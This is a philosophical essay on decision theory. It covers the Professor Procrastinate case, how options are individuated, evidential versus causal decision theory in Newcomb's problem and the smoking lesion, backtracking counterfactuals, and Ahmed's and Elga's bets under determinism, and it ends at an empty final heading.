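In one much-discussed case, dividing an option reverses the advice. Holly Smith described the original version in 1978. In Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 version, quoted in Nair's *Three Forms of Actualist Direct Consequentialism*, an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. If he accepted, nothing would prevent him from writing the review, but he would keep putting it off and never write it. That would be the worst outcome, because the book might get no review at all. Suppose that accepting and writing is worth 10, declining 5, and accepting but not writing 0.

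| Set of options | Values | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| {accept, decline} | 0, 5 | Decline |
| {accept and write, accept and not write, decline} | 10, 0, 5 | Accept and write |

In the first set, accepting is worth 0 because that is the value of what would happen if he accepted. The second set splits accepting into two acts, and the better one, accepting and writing, is worth more than declining. He can't accept and write without accepting, so he should accept according to the second set but decline according to the first.

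Actualists think that what Procrastinate ought to do depends on what he *would* do later. Their argument runs as follows:

1. He ought to accept or decline according to which would have the better outcome.
2. If he accepted, he would not write the review, and the outcome would be worth 0.
3. If he declined, the outcome would be worth 5.
4. So he ought to decline.

Possibilists think that it depends on what he *could* do later:

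1. He ought to carry out the best series of acts that he can perform.
2. He can accept and then write the review, which is worth 10, and no other series is as good.
3. If someone ought to do two things, he ought to do each of them.
4. So he ought to accept.

Both sides agree on the values and on what he would do. Possibilists reject the actualists' first premise. Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, agree that he ought to accept and write, but deny that he therefore ought to accept. On their view, he ought to decline and also ought to accept and write, and he can't do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply that if he did accept and write, it would be false that he wouldn't write after accepting, so the reason for declining would disappear. Hedden points out that this reply works only for what he ought to do given the facts. It doesn't work for what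 he ought to do given his beliefs, because writing the review later can't change what he believes now.

Other actualists say that accepting and writing is not a relevant option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith distinguished two kinds of ability. Procrastinate has the first kind if he can accept now and, having accepted, will be able to write. He has the second only if wanting now to write the review later would lead him to write it. If he would put it off no matter what he resolved today, he has only the first. *What Are Our Options?* defends a related view, on which an agent's options are the acts "scrupulously securable" by her at the time. To apply views like these, we need to know whether a firm resolution today would get the review written, which the story leaves out.

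Hedden reaches the actualist answer through his theory of decisions. Procrastinate can decide to decline, or decide to accept and leave the writing for later. If Bratman is right, Procrastinate can't decide to accept and write, because he believes he wouldn't carry out that decision. So he should decide to decline. Hedden adds that we can still criticise Procrastinate for having so little control over his later self.

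Critics of possibilism describe variants with more at stake. In one, Procrastinate has agreed to comment on a student's paper, and if he doesn't, the student will get no job offers and commit suicide. Possibilists still say that he ought to have agreed, but add that he has a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't do the work. They also accept that a friend should advise him to decline, but deny that the advice would be true. Fred Feldman compares the friend to someone directing a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child turning right, that person should tell him to turn left.

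Critics say actualists let Procrastinate off too easily, since his own laziness excuses him from the task. That is partly fair as a judgment of his character. But he has to answer the editor today, and if he is advised to accept and write, he will accept and not write. If no resolution he makes now would change that, he should decline.

### Choosing the comparison

Jackson and Pargetter think the right set of alternatives depends on the question. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they say that to find out whether an agent ought to do something, we should compare it with what he would do instead. To find out what he ought to do at a given time, we should compare all the most specific acts he could perform then. The post accepts their way of evaluating options but argues that there is little of substance in the dispute over which options to consider,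 since everyone agrees on how any named acts compare.

Nair shows that even actualists can reach different verdicts depending on which alternatives they compare. Under one rule, an act is obligatory if its outcome is better than the outcome of not doing it. Procrastinate then ought to decline and also ought to accept and write. Under G. E. Moore's rule, an act is compared with every act that the agent could do instead but could not combine with it. Declining is then not obligatory, because accepting and writing would be better. Accepting and writing is obligatory, but accepting is not, because accepting would in fact lead to the worst outcome.

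The value of 0 for accepting also depends on what we hold fixed when we suppose that he accepts. *Why would you do that?*, a blog post on causal decision theory, points out that accepting makes little sense given his actual motives. If we imagine motives that would make it sensible, such as a stronger sense of duty, he may finish the review. Accepting would then be worth 10 even in the two-option set. The post rejects this result because the reasoning treats his motives as if he could choose them. A commenter adds that if the review were due in half an hour, we might treat sitting down and writing it as one option, though we could also treat starting and continuing as separate decisions.

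Actualists usually assume that there is a fact about what he would do. *Probabilism* proposes an alternative for those who think that freedom requires an open future. If he has a probability *p* of writing the review after accepting, then accepting has an expected value of 10*p* and is better than declining when *p* is above one half.

### Missing and merged options

Whether Procrastinate writes the review does not depend on him relative to {accept, decline}, because he writes nothing either way, but it does relative to the three-option set, because he writes it in one of those alternatives. An editor who blames him for the missing review is relying on the three-option set. Someone predicting what will result from his answer can use {accept, decline}.

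Leaving out an option can hide a dependence but can't create one, because adding an alternative never removes one. Merging options can also hide a dependence. Hedden imagines someone who would like to skip church but believes that God punishes people who *decide* to skip it and spares those who oversleep. Suppose that going to church is worth 5, oversleeping 10 and deciding to stay home −100. If she thinks that only 2% of her absences would be deliberate, "staying home" has an expected utility of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8, which is better than going. But she can't choose to oversleep. She can only choose to stay home deliberately, which is worth −100, and the merged option gives that outcome a weight of only 2%.

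A merged option can also create a dependence if it includes something the agent can't choose. In an example of Schwarz's, someone gets a reward for closing her eyes unintentionally and a punishment for closing them intentionally. She can't choose to close them unintentionally, so her real options are to close them intentionally and to keep them open, and neither brings a reward. She decides to keep them open. If she closes them anyway, it will probably be by accident, so relative to {close, keep open}, her chance of a reward seems to depend on what she does.

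### When the menu changes the preferences

In Procrastinate's case, declining is worth 5 however we divide up his other options. In other cases, adding an option changes how much the agent values the ones she already had, which is called menu dependence. Suppose another reviewer values accepting at 3 and declining at 5, so she declines. The editor then lets her suggest a colleague instead. She doesn't want to burden anyone, so this option is worth only 1 to her. But declining without suggesting anyone now feels rude, so its value falls to 2. She therefore accepts, although accepting is still worth 3 to her.

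The editor has changed this reviewer's situation, whereas listing "accept and write" separately doesn't change Procrastinate's, since he could always have done it. We can often remove menu dependence by describing the outcomes more fully. For example, declining when she had nothing else to offer is a different outcome from declining when she could have helped find someone. The reviewer's ranking of these fuller outcomes can stay the same whichever menu she faces. We should therefore use the value of declining on the longer menu, which is 2, to work out what depends on her choice after the editor's addition.

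## Dependence read from evidence and from counterfactuals

People who agree on the options can still disagree about where each one leads. In Newcomb's problem, nearly everyone accepts the same two options and payoff table, but they disagree about how likely the agent should consider the million to be under each option, which is a disagreement about the outcome rule.

### Three formulas

EDT weights the utility of each possible outcome of an act *A* by how probable that outcome would be if the agent learned that she does *A*:

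EDT value of *A* = Σ P(*O* | *A*) × *u*(*O*)

Here *O* is a possible outcome, described fully enough to cover everything the agent cares about, including the act itself. Its utility is *u*(*O*), and Σ means we add up the products for all outcomes. P(*O* | *A*) is the conditional probability of *O* given *A*, which is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of *A*.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stalnaker suggested a different weight in a 1972 letter to Lewis. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea and published it in 1978:

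Counterfactual value of *A* = Σ P(*A* □→ *O*) × *u*(*O*)

The symbol □→ forms a counterfactual, so the agent now asks how confident she is that *O* would happen if she were to do *A*.

Lewis published a third formula in 1981:

Lewis's value of *A* = Σ P(*K*) × *u*(*A* & *K*)

*K* is a dependency hypothesis, a full specification of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. In effect, it is an outcome rule that covers all her options. The four rules for the man who may or may not quit smoking are examples. The agent doesn't know which rule is correct, so she works out how well *A* would do under each one and weights each result by how probable she thinks that rule is.

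The second and third formulas are both versions of CDT, and they give the same values as long as there is always a fact about which outcome each act would lead to. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, writes EDT in the same form as Lewis's formula, except with P(*K* | *A*) in place of CDT's P(*K*). An EDT agent therefore treats each act as evidence about which outcome rule is correct, while a CDT agent gives each rule the same weight whichever act she is considering.

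### Newcomb's problem in numbers

Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and that she values only money. Under EDT, the two acts are worth:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

Under CDT, she considers two dependency hypotheses, one in which the closed box contains the million and one in which it is empty. Let *m* be her probability for the first.

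- One box: *m* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *m* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *m*) × $1,000 = *m* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever *m* is. But how much she expects to get depends on *m*, and *m* depends on what she thinks she will do. It is about 0.9 if she is nearly certain that she will take one box, and about 0.1 if she is nearly certain that she will take both.

| | One box | Both boxes |
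|---|---|---|
| EDT | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| CDT, expecting to take one box | about $900,000 | about $901,000 |
| CDT, expecting to take both | about $100,000 | about $101,000 |

EDT and CDT assign the same expected payoff to the act she is about to perform and differ only on the alternative. If she is going to take both boxes, her expected payoff is about $101,000 under either theory. Taking only one box would have an expected payoff of $900,000 under EDT and $100,000 under CDT.

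The two theories therefore compare the same acts and differ on whether the prediction varies with them. In EDT's outcome rule, the probability of the million is 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both, so whether the closed box is full depends on what she does. In CDT's rule, the probability is *m* for both acts, so whether the box is full doesn't depend on what she does. Yudkowsky and Soares also let the prediction vary with the act, but their reason is that the predictor works out the output of the agent's own decision procedure. With these payoffs, EDT favours taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

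How we describe the states can hide this choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers a table whose columns are "right prediction" and "wrong prediction" instead of the two possible predictions.

| | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the agent gives the first column a probability of 0.9 for both acts, she gets $900,000 and $101,000, the same values as under EDT. She is holding the predictor's accuracy fixed and letting the prediction vary, although she may seem to be holding the state fixed, as a causal decision theorist would. Lewis's formula doesn't allow this, because its states must be independent of her act. The prediction has already been made, so her choice affects whether it is right.

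### The smoking lesion

Many people who find one-boxing attractive change their minds about EDT when they consider a medical case usually called the smoking lesion, though the hidden cause is often a gene. In Cavalcanti's version, adapted from Huw Price, a gene makes people more likely to smoke and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. About 20% of smokers have the gene, compared with 2% of non-smokers, and people without it almost never get this cancer. Fred knows all this, and he values smoking at 1 and cancer at −100.

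- EDT, smoking: 0.2 × (−99) + 0.8 × 1 = −19
- EDT, not smoking: 0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 0 = −2

So under EDT, Fred should not smoke. Let *g* be the probability he assigns to having the gene. Under CDT, smoking is worth 1 − 100*g* and not smoking is worth −100*g*, so he should smoke. Most people agree with CDT here, because smoking doesn't affect whether Fred has the gene.

This case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Having the gene corresponds to the empty box, and the pleasure of smoking corresponds to the extra $1,000. Anyone who would take one box but would tell Fred to smoke has to explain why the two cases differ.

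Ellery Eells proposed what became known as the tickle defence. If the gene makes people smoke by giving them a craving, Fred can notice whether he has the craving. Once he knows this, his decision gives him no further evidence about his genes. Suppose the craving leaves him with a 20% chance of having the gene whether he smokes or not. Then smoking is worth −19 and not smoking is worth −20, so EDT also recommends smoking. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls this sophisticated EDT, as opposed to the naive version that uses the raw statistics. He thinks it works by imitating CDT, because Fred in effect holds fixed whatever produces the misleading correlation.

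Eells applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. The agent's beliefs and desires lead to both her choice and the prediction. If she knows what they are, she learns nothing more from her choice about what is in the opaque box, so she should take both boxes. Critics reply that people don't always know their own motives, or how those motives lead to a choice.

This suggests that the better choice depends a lot on how much the predictor knows. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, examines a version in which the predictor estimates the probability that the agent will take one box and puts the million in the closed box with that probability. If the predictor knows nothing about her that she doesn't know herself, its estimate is the same as her own. That estimate stays the same whichever act she considers, so taking both boxes is better even by EDT's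 formula. If she thinks the predictor knows enough to be almost certain of her choice, taking one box is better.

An evidential decision theorist therefore has a good reason to treat the two cases differently. Fred can find out about his craving by paying attention, but the agent in Newcomb's problem can't find out everything a very good predictor knows about her.

This reply doesn't protect EDT from every case of this kind. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a software agent that trades stocks and assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its code, finds out whether there will be a scandal. He then sends the agent a message asking for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse.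 The message explains all this.

An agent that follows EDT pays when it gets the message, because given that it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while given that it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But paying does not prevent a scandal. An agent that would pay receives the message whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse has an expected loss of 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. One-boxers often point out which kind of agent ends up richer, but that comparison counts against EDT here.

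### Backtracking

Replacing conditional probabilities with counterfactuals isn't enough to get CDT's answer. If an agent took both boxes and found $1,000, taking one box would have given her either $1,000,000 or nothing, depending on what we hold fixed. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, thinks many of us can find an interpretation that makes each answer true, even when the predictor is perfect.

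The first reading backtracks, which means it lets something earlier than the choice, here the prediction, change along with the choice. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) describes the difference in terms of nearest worlds. For the one-boxer, in the nearest world where the agent chooses differently, the prediction is also different and still correct. For the two-boxer, the nearest such world has the same prediction, which is now wrong.

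If the agent uses the first reading with a 90% reliable predictor, the counterfactual formula gives $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. As Cavalcanti notes, Terry Horgan argued in 1981 that a backtracking reading leads to one-boxing. Gibbard and Harper's formula supports two-boxing only if we add a rule against backtracking.

CDT needs this rule because the agent is trying to work out what she can achieve. Fred might say, "If I didn't smoke, that would probably be because I don't have the gene." This may well be true, but not smoking won't remove the gene. If he counts the lower risk of cancer as a benefit of not smoking, he credits the act with an effect it doesn't have. Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news".

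To apply the rule, the agent also needs a view about what her choice causally influences because, according to Gallow, the counterfactuals that CDT uses hold fixed everything except her choice and what it causally influences. In the version that Vassend uses, she draws a diagram of causes and effects and then performs an intervention on it, setting her act to a chosen value and removing the arrows that lead to it from its usual causes. Fred's diagram has arrows from the gene to smoking and to cancer, but none from smoking to cancer. Once he removes the arrow from the gene to smoking, his choice is no longer evidence about whether he will get cancer.

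This procedure can't persuade someone who thinks the agent should take one box. They can accept the whole diagram, agree that nothing travels back in time to change the prediction, and still think the agent should go by what her choice reveals. The facts about the boxes don't settle which reading the agent should use.

### Would she have been unafraid?

Suppose a person who is afraid of heights decides not to walk to the edge of a cliff, and we ask how good it would have been if she had gone. The earlier fact here is her own fear, which is also her reason for staying away, whereas in Newcomb's problem it is a prediction, an event outside the agent.

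In *Why would you do that?*, Schwarz argues that every answer causes trouble. Suppose we let the agent's motives change so that going would make sense. Then, if she had gone, she would presumably not have been afraid. She may well think that standing at the edge without fear would be better than staying away in fear, so according to CDT she should go. This is clearly wrong, because deciding to walk to the edge wouldn't cure her fear. The approach also implies that any act she chose would maximize expected utility, since her motives would always change to fit it, but people can choose badly.

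If we hold her fear fixed, she would be walking towards the edge despite having every reason not to, perhaps because of some glitch in her brain. She would probably turn round at once, wonder what had happened and see a doctor. People don't usually have this in mind when they ask how good it would be to go to the edge. If we say that each version has some chance of being what would have happened, we get both problems.

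Gallow replied in the comments that we hold some background assumptions fixed when we evaluate counterfactuals. For example, Bob wouldn't have noticed if Gallow had worn a pink shirt today. Bob would have noticed if Gallow's shirt had suddenly turned pink in front of him, but we assume that shirts don't change colour, so we imagine that Gallow put on a pink shirt in the morning. In the cliff case, he suggests, we assume that her beliefs and desires don't suddenly change when she chooses, and that she acts for some reason that continues to motivate her. Under these assumptions, she would be afraid and keep walking.

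Schwarz objected that if she had no reason at all to go, then when someone asked her why she was going, she would either notice that she was making a bizarre mistake or be unable to think about her own choices. He also pointed out that the shirt example itself backtracks, since we change what happened in the morning.

Gallow's suggestion still seems right about the fear, which should stay fixed for the same reason as the prediction. But it leaves open what goes on in her mind between the fear and the first step. This won't matter in most decisions, because the view from the cliff and the danger of falling are much the same however she came to be walking there. Where it does matter, banning backtracking isn't enough, because something shortly before the act has to be different and we still have to decide what.

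### Acts the agent is sure she won't perform

Conditional probability has a more basic limitation. P(*O* | *A*) is P(*O* and *A*) divided by P(*A*), so it is undefined if the agent is certain that she won't do *A*. EDT then can't assign *A* a value.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that this happens whenever a deterministic agent is described accurately enough, because every act it won't perform has probability zero. Hoang responds by requiring the agent to be slightly unsure of her own decision. The agent may have examined her decision-making a few seconds ago, but it could have changed since, so she should give every option some probability above zero.

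Soares and Fallenstein think this sort of uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two acts and would take the better one only if cosmic rays had damaged it. If the better act is worth 100, the worse one is worth 90, and the damage reduces the value of the outcome by 50, then EDT values the better act at 50, because taking it would mean the agent was damaged. The agent therefore takes the worse act, as it expected to. All the probabilities are now well defined, but they reflect what would lead the agent to take the better act, and the agent should instead consider what that act would achieve.

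*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) fills in the missing probabilities differently. When an agent considers an act it would never perform, it concludes that it must be in a different universe from the actual one and works out what to expect there. This gives every act a value, but the agent seems open to the same mistake as before, because the other universe may be better or worse for reasons unrelated to the act.

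The philosopher Isaac Levi held that a person who is still deliberating has no probabilities for her own acts, which would leave EDT without a formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, James Joyce thinks that a deliberating agent can have such probabilities, and that CDT doesn't need them in any case. The counterfactual formula applies even when she is sure that she won't do *A*, because it uses the probabilities of what would happen if she did.

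Lewis's formula has a related problem. The agent works out *u*(*A* & *K*) by supposing that *A* and *K* are both true, but in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, she may be certain that she won't both take one box and find it empty. Lewis replied that no rational agent should be that certain, though she can give this combination an extremely small probability.

### Candidates for the actual world

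One view is meant to avoid reasoning about the act not taken. On this view, an agent can't change which world is actual, and her alternatives are the worlds that might be actual as far as she can tell. In Newcomb's problem, she can list the worlds where she takes one box and the worlds where she takes both, and note what she receives in each. When she acts, she learns which group her own world belongs to.

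This fits well with determinism, since it doesn't require anything the laws forbid. It also explains why an agent who doesn't yet know what she will do can seriously consider two acts when only one will happen.

The main objection is that this describes how agents fare without explaining how they decide. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects to the similar idea that agents simply invent their counterfactuals. That idea "doesn't dissolve the mystery", because intelligent agents do something in the real world that leads them to good decisions, and we still want to know what it is. If the agent picks the act that goes with the better candidate worlds, she is following EDT, and Fred will give up smoking because non-smokers usually don't have the gene. To use another method, she needs a rule for which worlds to compare. Once she has worked out what she will do, the worlds where she does something else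 are no longer candidates, so she has nothing left to compare.

### Coins that nobody tossed

The counterfactual formula can fail too. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet on a coin that he will toss if she accepts. The bet costs $100 and pays $1 if the coin lands heads, so she would lose either $99 or $100 and should obviously refuse.

Gallow uses this bet to show what happens if there is no fact about how the coin would land. Then "if she accepted, she would lose $99" isn't true, and neither is "if she accepted, she would lose $100". If she is sure of this, she gives both sentences a probability of zero, and accepting has a value of 0 × (−99) + 0 × (−100) = 0. Refusing also has a value of 0, so the formula permits her to accept a bet on which she is certain to lose at least $99.

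Stalnaker's approach avoids this if there is always a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. Lewis denied that there is, but he thought there is a fact about what the *chances* would be. His dependency hypotheses therefore specify a chance for each outcome under each act. If the agent accepted, the coin would have a 50% chance of landing heads, so accepting is worth 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −$99.50.

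Chances solve the problem for coins, but Joyce doubts they are always available. Suppose you had one more child than you ever actually have. What is the chance that she would become a dentist? Joyce thinks this question has no answer, because nothing about the actual world makes any particular number reasonable.

Joyce and Howard Sobel use a method called imaging instead. The agent takes each world that might be actual and moves its probability to worlds where she does *A*, dividing it among several if necessary. In the coin case, half the probability goes to worlds where the coin lands heads and half to worlds where it lands tails, which again gives −$99.50.

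Joyce requires these probabilities to match what the agent expects the chances to be, if there are facts about those chances. Otherwise, any probability from 0 to 1 meets his requirement. She can still calculate the value of having another child, but the probability she uses for the dentist comes from her own view of what would be likely, and nothing in the actual world shows that it is right.

### Counterfactual or causal?

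All these versions of CDT use counterfactuals or can be restated in terms of them, which raises the question of what makes the theory causal. According to Gallow, Hedden argued in 2023 that "counterfactual decision theory" differs from causal decision theory and is better. Gallow replies that it is the most popular version of causal decision theory.

In Hedden's first case, you want a window broken, and someone has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw a rock too, yours will knock the first one aside and break the window, but you will have wasted some energy. You clearly shouldn't throw. Hedden admits that every existing version of CDT implies this, but thinks it conflicts with the idea that you should choose acts that cause good results, since your throw would cause the window to break.

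Gallow distinguishes between causing an event and influencing whether it happens. Your throw would cause the window to break, and you would be responsible for the damage, but you have no influence over whether it breaks. Similarly, in the case of the two assassins, the dictator's death doesn't depend on whether the first one fires. Gallow thinks CDT has always been about influence, though its founders sometimes described it as being about causing good results.

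The second case is about acts that people value for their own sake. Suppose you can go for a walk or stay home before dinner, and you don't know whether dessert will be cake or jello. A walk followed by cake is worth 4 to you, a walk followed by jello 2, staying home with cake 2, and staying home with jello 0. Hedden worries that CDT ignores the value of the walk, because a walk doesn't cause itself. Gallow answers that the outcomes in Lewis's formula include the act. If cake and jello are equally likely, walking is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 and staying home is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, so you should walk.

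In the third case, you must choose between two bets on a proposition *Q*, which is true if the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that you take bet A. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic.

| | *Q* is true | *Q* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Win $1 | Lose $10 |
| Bet B | Win $10 | Lose $1 |

Bet B pays more in both columns. Hedden argues that CDT therefore implies you should take B, since you have no control over the initial state or the laws. This would be bad advice, because you are certain to lose $1 if you take B and almost certain to win $1 if you take A.

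Gallow replies that you can't take bet B while *Q* is true, so winning $10 is impossible and B isn't better in every possible state. Lewis also required every dependency hypothesis to be compatible with every option, and *Q* isn't compatible with taking B.

Gallow's replies to the first two cases are convincing, and most of the dispute is about what to call the theory. The two sides do disagree about chance. Hedden, like Joyce, suspects that if there is no fact about what would happen, there may be no fact about the chances either. The third case is harder, because Gallow's reply removes Hedden's argument for bet B without showing that CDT recommends bet A. CDT's recommendation depends on whether the past or the laws would have been different if you had chosen the other bet, and Hedden's own theory depends on this too.

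## Holding the past or the laws fixed

Hedden's third case raises a general problem about determinism. If the laws of nature are deterministic, then in any world where the commuter stays for a second cup, either the past is different or something happens that our laws don't allow. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, follows the philosopher Cian Dorr in presenting the problem as four claims. Applied to the commuter, they are:

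1. If she had stayed, nothing would have violated the laws.
2. If she had stayed, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. If she had stayed, something that is actually true would have been false.
4. If two things would have been the case had she stayed, then whatever they jointly entail would have been the case too.

Each claim is plausible, but they can't all be true. Unbroken deterministic laws and the actual initial conditions together entail everything that happens, including her leaving. By claims 1, 2 and 4, everything that actually happens would still have happened if she had stayed, which contradicts claim 3.

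Without claim 3, nothing would depend on what anyone does. Every outcome rule would be constant, and under CDT all of an agent's options would always have the same value. Some people who think determinism rules out free choice may welcome this. Gallow points out that scientific explanations also rely on counterfactuals, so giving up claim 3 would undermine them too. Most philosophers therefore give up claim 1 or claim 2.

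### A small miracle or a slightly different past

Lewis gave up claim 1. In his 1979 account, the nearest world where the commuter stays is exactly like ours until shortly before she would have left. Then something small happens that our laws forbid (perhaps a few extra neurons fire), and she stays. After that, everything follows our laws again. Lewis called this event a miracle, but it violates only our laws, not those of the world where it happens.

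Dorr gives up claim 2. On his view, in the nearest world where she stays, our laws hold without exception and history looks the same on a large scale. But the microscopic details differ slightly, all the way back to the beginning of the universe, and these differences lead to her staying.

Both views have strange consequences. McNamara repeats an example that Dorr used against Lewis in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. Frank has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is in fact true. On Lewis's view, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, a miracle would have violated that law, so Frank would have devoted his whole career to a mistake. On Dorr's view, Frank would still have been right, but the universe would have started out differently.

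This makes no difference to most decisions. The commuter's train leaves at the same time on both views. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the closed box are part of large-scale history, so they are the same on both views, and a causal decision theorist takes both boxes. But the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised bets in which the payoff depends on the very thing that Lewis or Dorr allows to change.

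### Betting on the past

McNamara's version of Ahmed's first bet has the same payoffs as Hedden's case. The agent is almost certain that *L*, a statement of some deterministic laws, is true. *H* describes the state of the world at some time in the distant past. *H* and *L* together entail that she takes bet A. If *H* is false, *L* entails that she takes bet B.

| | *H* is true | *H* is false |
|---|---|---|
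| Bet A | Win $1 | Lose $10 |
| Bet B | Win $10 | Lose $1 |

She should apparently take bet A. If she takes it, *H* is almost certainly true and she wins $1. If she takes bet B, *H* is almost certainly false and she loses $1.

Suppose she follows CDT and uses Lewis's small miracles. *H* is about the past, so it has the same truth value whichever bet she takes. If *h* is her probability for *H*, the bets are worth:

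- Bet A: *h* × 1 + (1 − *h*) × (−10) = 11*h* − 10
- Bet B: *h* × 10 + (1 − *h*) × (−1) = 11*h* − 1

Bet B is worth $9 more whatever *h* is, so she should take it. As she does, she becomes almost certain that *H* is false and that she will lose $1. She still prefers bet B, because she thinks bet A would have cost her $10.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes a case in which the loss is certain. The agent is certain that determinism is true. She bets by raising her arm (bet B) or keeping it down, and the proposition at stake is that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of the actual world, necessitates that she keeps it down. She knows that if she raises her arm, the proposition is false and she loses $1, but according to CDT with small miracles, she should still raise it.

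Gallow's answer to Hedden, that winning the $10 is impossible, doesn't help in McNamara's case. There, she could take bet B while *H* is true, but only in a world that violates *L*. CDT counts the $10 she would win in that world, although she is almost certain that our world doesn't violate *L*.

With Dorr's counterfactuals, CDT recommends bet A, because the laws stay the same and *H* changes with her choice. But Kment gives another bet as a problem for anyone who holds the laws fixed. It has the same payoffs, but the proposition is now that the laws, whatever they are, together with the state the *actual* world was in yesterday, necessitate that she keeps her arm down. If the laws don't vary with her choice, neither does the truth of this proposition. Raising her arm is again worth $9 more, even though she is again certain to lose $1 by doing it.

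### Betting on the laws

Ahmed's second bet is about the laws. In Gallow's version, the agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing violates them.

| | There is no miracle | There is a miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

She is certain to get $10 from bet A if she takes it, and $1 from bet B if she takes that. With small miracles, however, CDT compares them as follows:

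- Suppose she is going to take bet A. It pays $10. If she had taken bet B, there would have been a miracle, so bet B would have paid $11.
- Suppose she is going to take bet B. It pays $1. If she had taken bet A, there would have been a miracle, so bet A would have paid $0.

Bet B comes out $1 better in both cases, so CDT recommends it.

Dorr's view gives the right answer here, because there is no miracle whichever bet she takes. Gallow then replaces "there is no miracle" with "the initial conditions were *c*", which she is also certain of. If a different choice would have meant different initial conditions, the same two steps lead her to bet B.

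Some philosophers distrust these cases. According to McNamara, James Joyce has argued that an agent can't see herself as free in some of them, so they aren't genuine decisions. Dorr thinks bets on the past like Gallow's are too outlandish for our intuitions about them to count for much. But anyone who accepts CDT's reasoning about a nearly perfect predictor already relies on intuitions about an outlandish case.

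### Elga's dilemma

Adam Elga argued in 2022 that a causal decision theorist can't avoid the difficulty by finding a better rule for what to hold fixed. Fusco restates his proof in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023). An agent can raise her hand or keep it down, and she is confident that a set of deterministic laws *D* is true. *H* now covers all the initial conditions that, under *D*, lead to her raising her hand. She faces two separate decision problems, each with these two acts as options.

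| | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $1 if *D* is true, otherwise nothing | $1,000,000 if *H* is true, otherwise nothing |
| Keep hand down | $1 if *D* is false, otherwise nothing | $1,001,000 if *H* is true, otherwise $1,000 |

In the first problem, she should bet on the laws by raising her hand. The second is a Newcomb problem in which the laws take the place of the predictor, so a causal decision theorist wants to keep her hand down and collect the extra $1,000. An evidential decision theorist has no difficulty with either problem and raises her hand in both.

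Elga allows the agent to suppose an act in any way she likes, provided that she never gives any probability to a combination that *D* rules out. His proof can be put in four steps:

1. The case for keeping her hand down in the second problem doesn't depend on the amounts, so it has to work even if the extra is one cent. *H* must therefore be at least as probable supposing she keeps her hand down as supposing she raises it.
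2. *D* and *H* together entail that she raises her hand. So, supposing she keeps it down, *H* can be true only if *D* is false, and *D* is at least as likely to be false as *H* is to be true.
3. Supposing she raises her hand, *D* can be true only if *H* is. So *H* is at least as probable as *D*.
4. Putting these together, *D* is at least as likely to be false if she keeps her hand down as it is to be true if she raises it. Keeping her hand down is therefore at least as good in the first problem too.

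For example, let *H* have a probability of 0.5 whichever act she supposes. Then there is at least a 50% chance that *D* is false if she keeps her hand down, and at most a 50% chance that *D* is true if she raises it. She no longer has any reason to prefer betting on *D*, however confident of it she was beforehand.

The proof covers small miracles, small changes to the past and any mixture of the two. Elga thinks that people who are convinced by CDT's argument for two-boxing have some reason to take bet B on the past as well, because the same argument applies there. McNamara, Kment and Gallow want to resist this conclusion.

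### Credences that move during deliberation

The proof also assumes that the agent has the same probabilities in both problems. Fusco rejects this assumption, using Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, on which an agent's probabilities change as she leans towards an act. Leaning towards raising her hand gives her evidence that the laws predicted it, which makes *H* more probable, while leaning the other way makes *H* less probable. If she leans towards raising her hand in the first problem and keeping it down in the second, her probabilities differ between the two. Elga's chain of comparisons then fails, because it combines a requirement from the first problem with one from the second.

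This reply makes the right act depend on how her deliberation goes as well as on her initial beliefs. It also isn't enough to defend Lewis's small miracles. McNamara considers a bet like Elga's first problem and shows that, under Lewis's rule, betting against the laws is at least as good as betting on them, whatever her probabilities are. Since no shift in her probabilities can change this, she still needs a different way to evaluate the act she is leaning away from.

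### Changing the counterfactuals

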